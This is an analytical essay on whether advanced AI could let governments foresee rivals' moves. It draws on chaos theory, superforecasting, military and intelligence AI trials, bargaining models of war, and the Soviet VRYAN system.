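Even with complete access to a rival's files, a leading AI might not be able to predict what the rival will do. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast made from slightly inaccurate measurements soon becomes useless. Weather simulations, for instance, are less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

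More precise measurement does little to extend a forecast. Suppose errors double every day, and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold, which takes ten days. Instruments twice as precise would add one day to the forecast, and instruments a thousand times as precise would add ten.

Single neurons can behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they accept that nobody has established how much chaos affects the brain as a whole. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact path isn't. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A government's general direction may likewise be easier to foresee than the day it acts.

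A second reply is that people may still be far from the limits of prediction. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. The best of them also beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

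It isn't clear how much better than the superforecasters an AI could become. AI has caught up with them since Sotala wrote but hasn't clearly passed them. Sotala also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who considered long-term political forecasting close to impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

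Practice may not make an AI better at predicting secret decisions. Weather forecasters improve because they quickly find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and a developer training such an AI would likewise have few known outcomes to train it on.

A third reply, from commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post, is that intelligence is more about acting than predicting. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in places where the next shot is easy. An AI could similarly recommend plans that don't rely on unpredictable events. For example, a government that wants to prevent an invasion can arm the likely victim without knowing when the invasion would come.

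Unlike a pinball table, however, a government or company can resist being manipulated. One commenter pointed out that people who keep watching a system can undo someone else's interference with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If they suspected it was AI propaganda, they might even become more determined to resist.

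### Why outwitting an equal is still a gamble

Competent enemies learn to be unpredictable, for example by choosing at random between two mountain passes. Weisiger therefore expects even a perfect intelligence to lose a significant share of its contests with them.

Weisiger's main example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. German commanders deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come. French and British forces moved into the Low Countries while the main German force came through the Ardennes, further south. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an advanced AI might have identified the plan as Germany's best option, but that it would still have been a gamble.

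Better odds help most when a side can compete many times. Suppose AI raises a side's chance of winning each contest from 50% to 65%. Over 100 contests of equal importance, that side is almost certain to win more than it loses, but in a single war it still has a 35% chance of defeat. Better prediction is therefore more useful to a company that sets thousands of prices, or to a hacking team that tries thousands of targets, than to a government deciding whether to start a war.

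Pruet and colleagues describe one way better planning could produce a more dramatic advantage. They define a planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead for which a side can reliably work out the consequences. Some moves are traps that look attractive unless a side looks more than a certain number of decisions ahead.

For example, moving supply depots closer to the front might speed up every delivery but leave the depots exposed seven decisions later. A staff that can plan only five decisions ahead will move them because it can't foresee the exposure. An opponent that can plan eight ahead would avoid this mistake and could deliberately set similar traps that the staff couldn't see. Planning two or three steps further ahead could therefore matter a great deal, though the size of the advantage depends on how many such traps real campaigns contain.

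The leader's AI could also have weaknesses. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find, just as researchers found one in the Go program KataGo.

### Whether anyone acts on the warning

An attack can succeed because it looks too risky for anyone to try. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Brenner compares this to 1941, when senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack was too improbable.

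His most recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. American forces were using AI heavily at the time. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that they struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. There is no public information on whether the AI output included a warning about the strait, so the case is evidence only that using AI in planning doesn't guarantee that leaders will be open-minded.

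A forecast that nobody can explain is easy to dismiss. Linda Weissgold, the CIA's former deputy director of analysis, told Bajak that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" from an intelligence agency. The retired general Stanley McChrystal, who advises the forecasting company Rhombus Power, disagrees. He argues in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) that clear indicators pressure leaders because "they can't pretend that it's not likely to happen".

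Leaders may find it easier to pretend if they have several AI systems to choose from. Brenner notes that different systems already compete inside the American government and expects them to disagree. Officials could then promote the forecast that suits their superiors, just as they can politicise intelligence without AI.

Sensible decisions often require less accurate forecasts than people suppose. If precautions cost $5 million and would prevent $50 million in losses from an attack, a government should take them whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. An AI that could raise its estimate from 40% to 80% would be much more impressive, but the government should already have acted at 40%.

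### What militaries and spy agencies have tried

The clearest success was against a weak enemy that attacked often. Raven Sentry, an American system for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, had reached 70% accuracy by October 2020, according to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*. Human analysts were about as accurate but far slower. The analysts used its warnings to decide where to point spy satellites and which communications to intercept, so a wrong warning usually only wasted some of their time.

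Trials involving stronger rivals have been less informative. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) describes an exercise that July in which 11 American commands combined data from satellites, planes and other sources. In the scenario, a rival such as China or Russia might threaten the Panama Canal. According to The Watch (2021), General Glen VanHerck, who led the exercise, said that seeing "days in advance" gave commanders more options for deterrence. But the rival in the exercise was scripted, so it didn't try to mislead the software as a real one would.

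Four months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Rhombus Power told a US government client there was an 80% chance of a full-scale invasion, according to Bajak. Its system uses only public and commercial data, including more than 5,000 data streams. The company's founder told The National that it had noticed unusual activity at important locations and then examined details such as purchases near Russian bases.

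One correct forecast at 80% is weak evidence, because a forecaster who gave every alarming situation an 80% chance would sometimes be right too. The warning wasn't unusually early either. President Biden sent the CIA director to Moscow in early November 2021, less than four months before the invasion, to confront Russian officials about their plans.

Conflict Forecast, an academic project that looks for patterns in six million news articles, detected a surge of Russian reporting on military activity in April 2023. Two months later, the Wagner mercenary group mutinied. One of the researchers said the surge might have been a sign of the mutiny, but nobody had used the surge to predict a mutiny.

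Conflict forecasts can look better than they are. The project found that about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one in the same country, so a system could anticipate most outbreaks just by listing recent war zones, without any information about anyone's plans. A war between the United States and China would belong to the other 10%, which researchers call the "hard problem".

The CIA has also tried opponent modelling directly. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that the agency spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The CIA hasn't published any measure of how closely the virtual leaders' answers match what the real leaders do.

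By 2026 armed forces were using AI much more widely, but mainly to organise information and speed up planning. NATO announced in August that its Maven system was fully operational. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) describes Maven's use in exercises to improve commanders' awareness and speed up their decisions. This can shorten the time between seeing a threat and responding to it, which helps even when nobody predicted the threat.

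### Which moves are easiest to foresee

A move is easier to foresee if it takes a long time, involves many people and needs heavy equipment.

| Rival's move | What outsiders can see beforehand | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips and building data centres | Orders, construction and power lines, months or years ahead | Smuggled or rented chips |
| Releasing an AI model | The developer's usual timing and the scores of its earlier models | The new model's abilities, and any late decision to delay it |
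| Mobilising an army | Trains, fuel and field hospitals, weeks or months ahead | Whether the leader will order an attack |
| A leader's sudden decision | Speeches, habits and past choices | The decision, sometimes even from the leader's own staff |

In an AI race, governments can predict a rival's computing power much better than how the rival will use it. Delaney makes the same distinction in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, and expects this use to become harder to predict as developers keep their best models private for longer. He thinks spies inside the leading project could make up for much of this. Pruet and colleagues warn that a major advance inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible to see from outside.

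Release dates are partly predictable. An outsider could have predicted from OpenAI's recent pace that GPT-6.1 Astra would come out in autumn 2026, but it would have been harder to predict that OpenAI researchers' safety concerns would stop the release.

A government can also foresee a rival's new technology and still misjudge its effects. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that most analysts before the First World War knew about machine guns and barbed wire but failed to see how strongly they would favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is easier to predict the effects of having more of an existing weapon than the effects of a new one, because armies work out how to use new weapons partly by trial and error.

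### One predictor, two predictors, and a follower who knows

A leader would gain most from a predictive AI if its rivals had nothing similar and didn't know about it. The rivals would have no reason to change their habits, so the leader could watch the places where the AI expected them to act. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces this way, "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

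Such a monopoly would be hard to keep while companies sell access to their best models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces. A government could still keep an advantage through secret data or a specialised system that it didn't sell.

If both sides have similar AI, each can use it to test its own plans. A follower could describe its situation to a model like the leader's, ask which moves an outsider would expect, and choose a different one. The leader could anticipate that too, and so on. Brenner expects AI to "supercharge predictive competition" rather than settle it. He adds that if all of a government's systems agreed, a surprise would become more likely, presumably because nobody would prepare for anything else.

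Some evidence suggests that people don't change their strategy much when a rival has better AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations in which experienced national security officials and experts faced a rival great power whose use of AI varied. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the simulations date from early 2023, when AI was far weaker and the players had less reason to fear it.

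A follower that knows a leader is modelling it can adapt even without good AI of its own. It can vary its routines, stage false alarms, decide later and tell fewer people. But these precautions also make its own plans harder to carry out. Russia told so few of its soldiers about the invasion of Ukraine that many units went in unprepared. The leader's AI might therefore weaken a rival's attack without predicting it, by making the rival too secretive to prepare properly.

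### Whether better foresight prevents wars

Delaney uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. One cause is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate them. The other cause is that states cannot make binding promises to each other.

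Better prediction would probably help with the first cause. Suppose two states are disputing territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If both agree that the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect to gain 50 from a war and the weaker state can expect to gain 30. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

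If the stronger state thinks its chance of winning is 80%, but the weaker state thinks the stronger's chance is 50%, the stronger will demand at least 70 and the weaker will concede no more than 60, so no settlement satisfies both. An AI that led them to the same accurate estimate would make a deal possible again, but only if both trusted it. The weaker state would have little reason to trust an estimate from its rival's AI.

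Reconnaissance satellites offer some indirect evidence. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* reports that states with such satellites are significantly less likely to take part in military disputes with many casualties. Satellites make surprise attacks harder and give states less to guess about. But the states that own them also tend to be rich and well armed, which could explain part of the difference. The paper questions whether AI would have the same effect, because governments that want a better deal have an incentive to create uncertainty and be unpredictable.

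Under the second cause, accurate prediction could make war more likely. Suppose a follower would have a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance in two years, when the leader's AI has improved. If the follower values the prize at 100 and its losses from war at 20, fighting now is worth 30 to it and fighting later is worth −10. The leader could promise it 40 in exchange for peace, but nothing would make the leader keep that promise in two years. An accurate forecast of the leader's progress would then make an early attack more tempting.

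Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI brings its benefits gradually, a follower loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if a small lead could quickly become decisive, the follower has a much stronger reason to strike first.

Foresight can also embolden the leader. Pruet and colleagues note that a government that understands its rival better may become confident that it can win. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. An AI would undermine a rival's confidence that it could retaliate if it predicted the movements of the rival's missile submarines, but not if it only predicted the rival's budget.

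### The Soviet computer that watched for war

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to predict an American nuclear attack with a computer model called VRYAN. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a special KGB unit ran the model, which compared the strength of the two sides. It was meant to warn Soviet leaders when their country had become so weak that striking first might be justified.

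Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the report's finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on this model, which had more than 40,000 weighted elements.

Soviet and East German spies also looked for signs of an attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, including activity in the White House parking lot. According to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. A better computer might have weighed the evidence more sensibly, but it would still have received reports from people ordered to look for danger.

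In November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without realising it.

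American forecasting failed too. In 1984, US intelligence agencies stated confidently that Soviet leaders didn't see a real danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence didn't support such certainty. It recommended that analysts set out several explanations of a rival's behaviour and, for each one, estimate how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

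RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a similar use for modern AI, which could map millions of ways a crisis might develop instead of predicting one outcome. For Able Archer, the important possibility was that the Soviet Union was preparing for war because it was afraid. The NATO officers running the exercise did nothing when they saw signs of the Soviet alert. The Board judged that they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the alert might mean.
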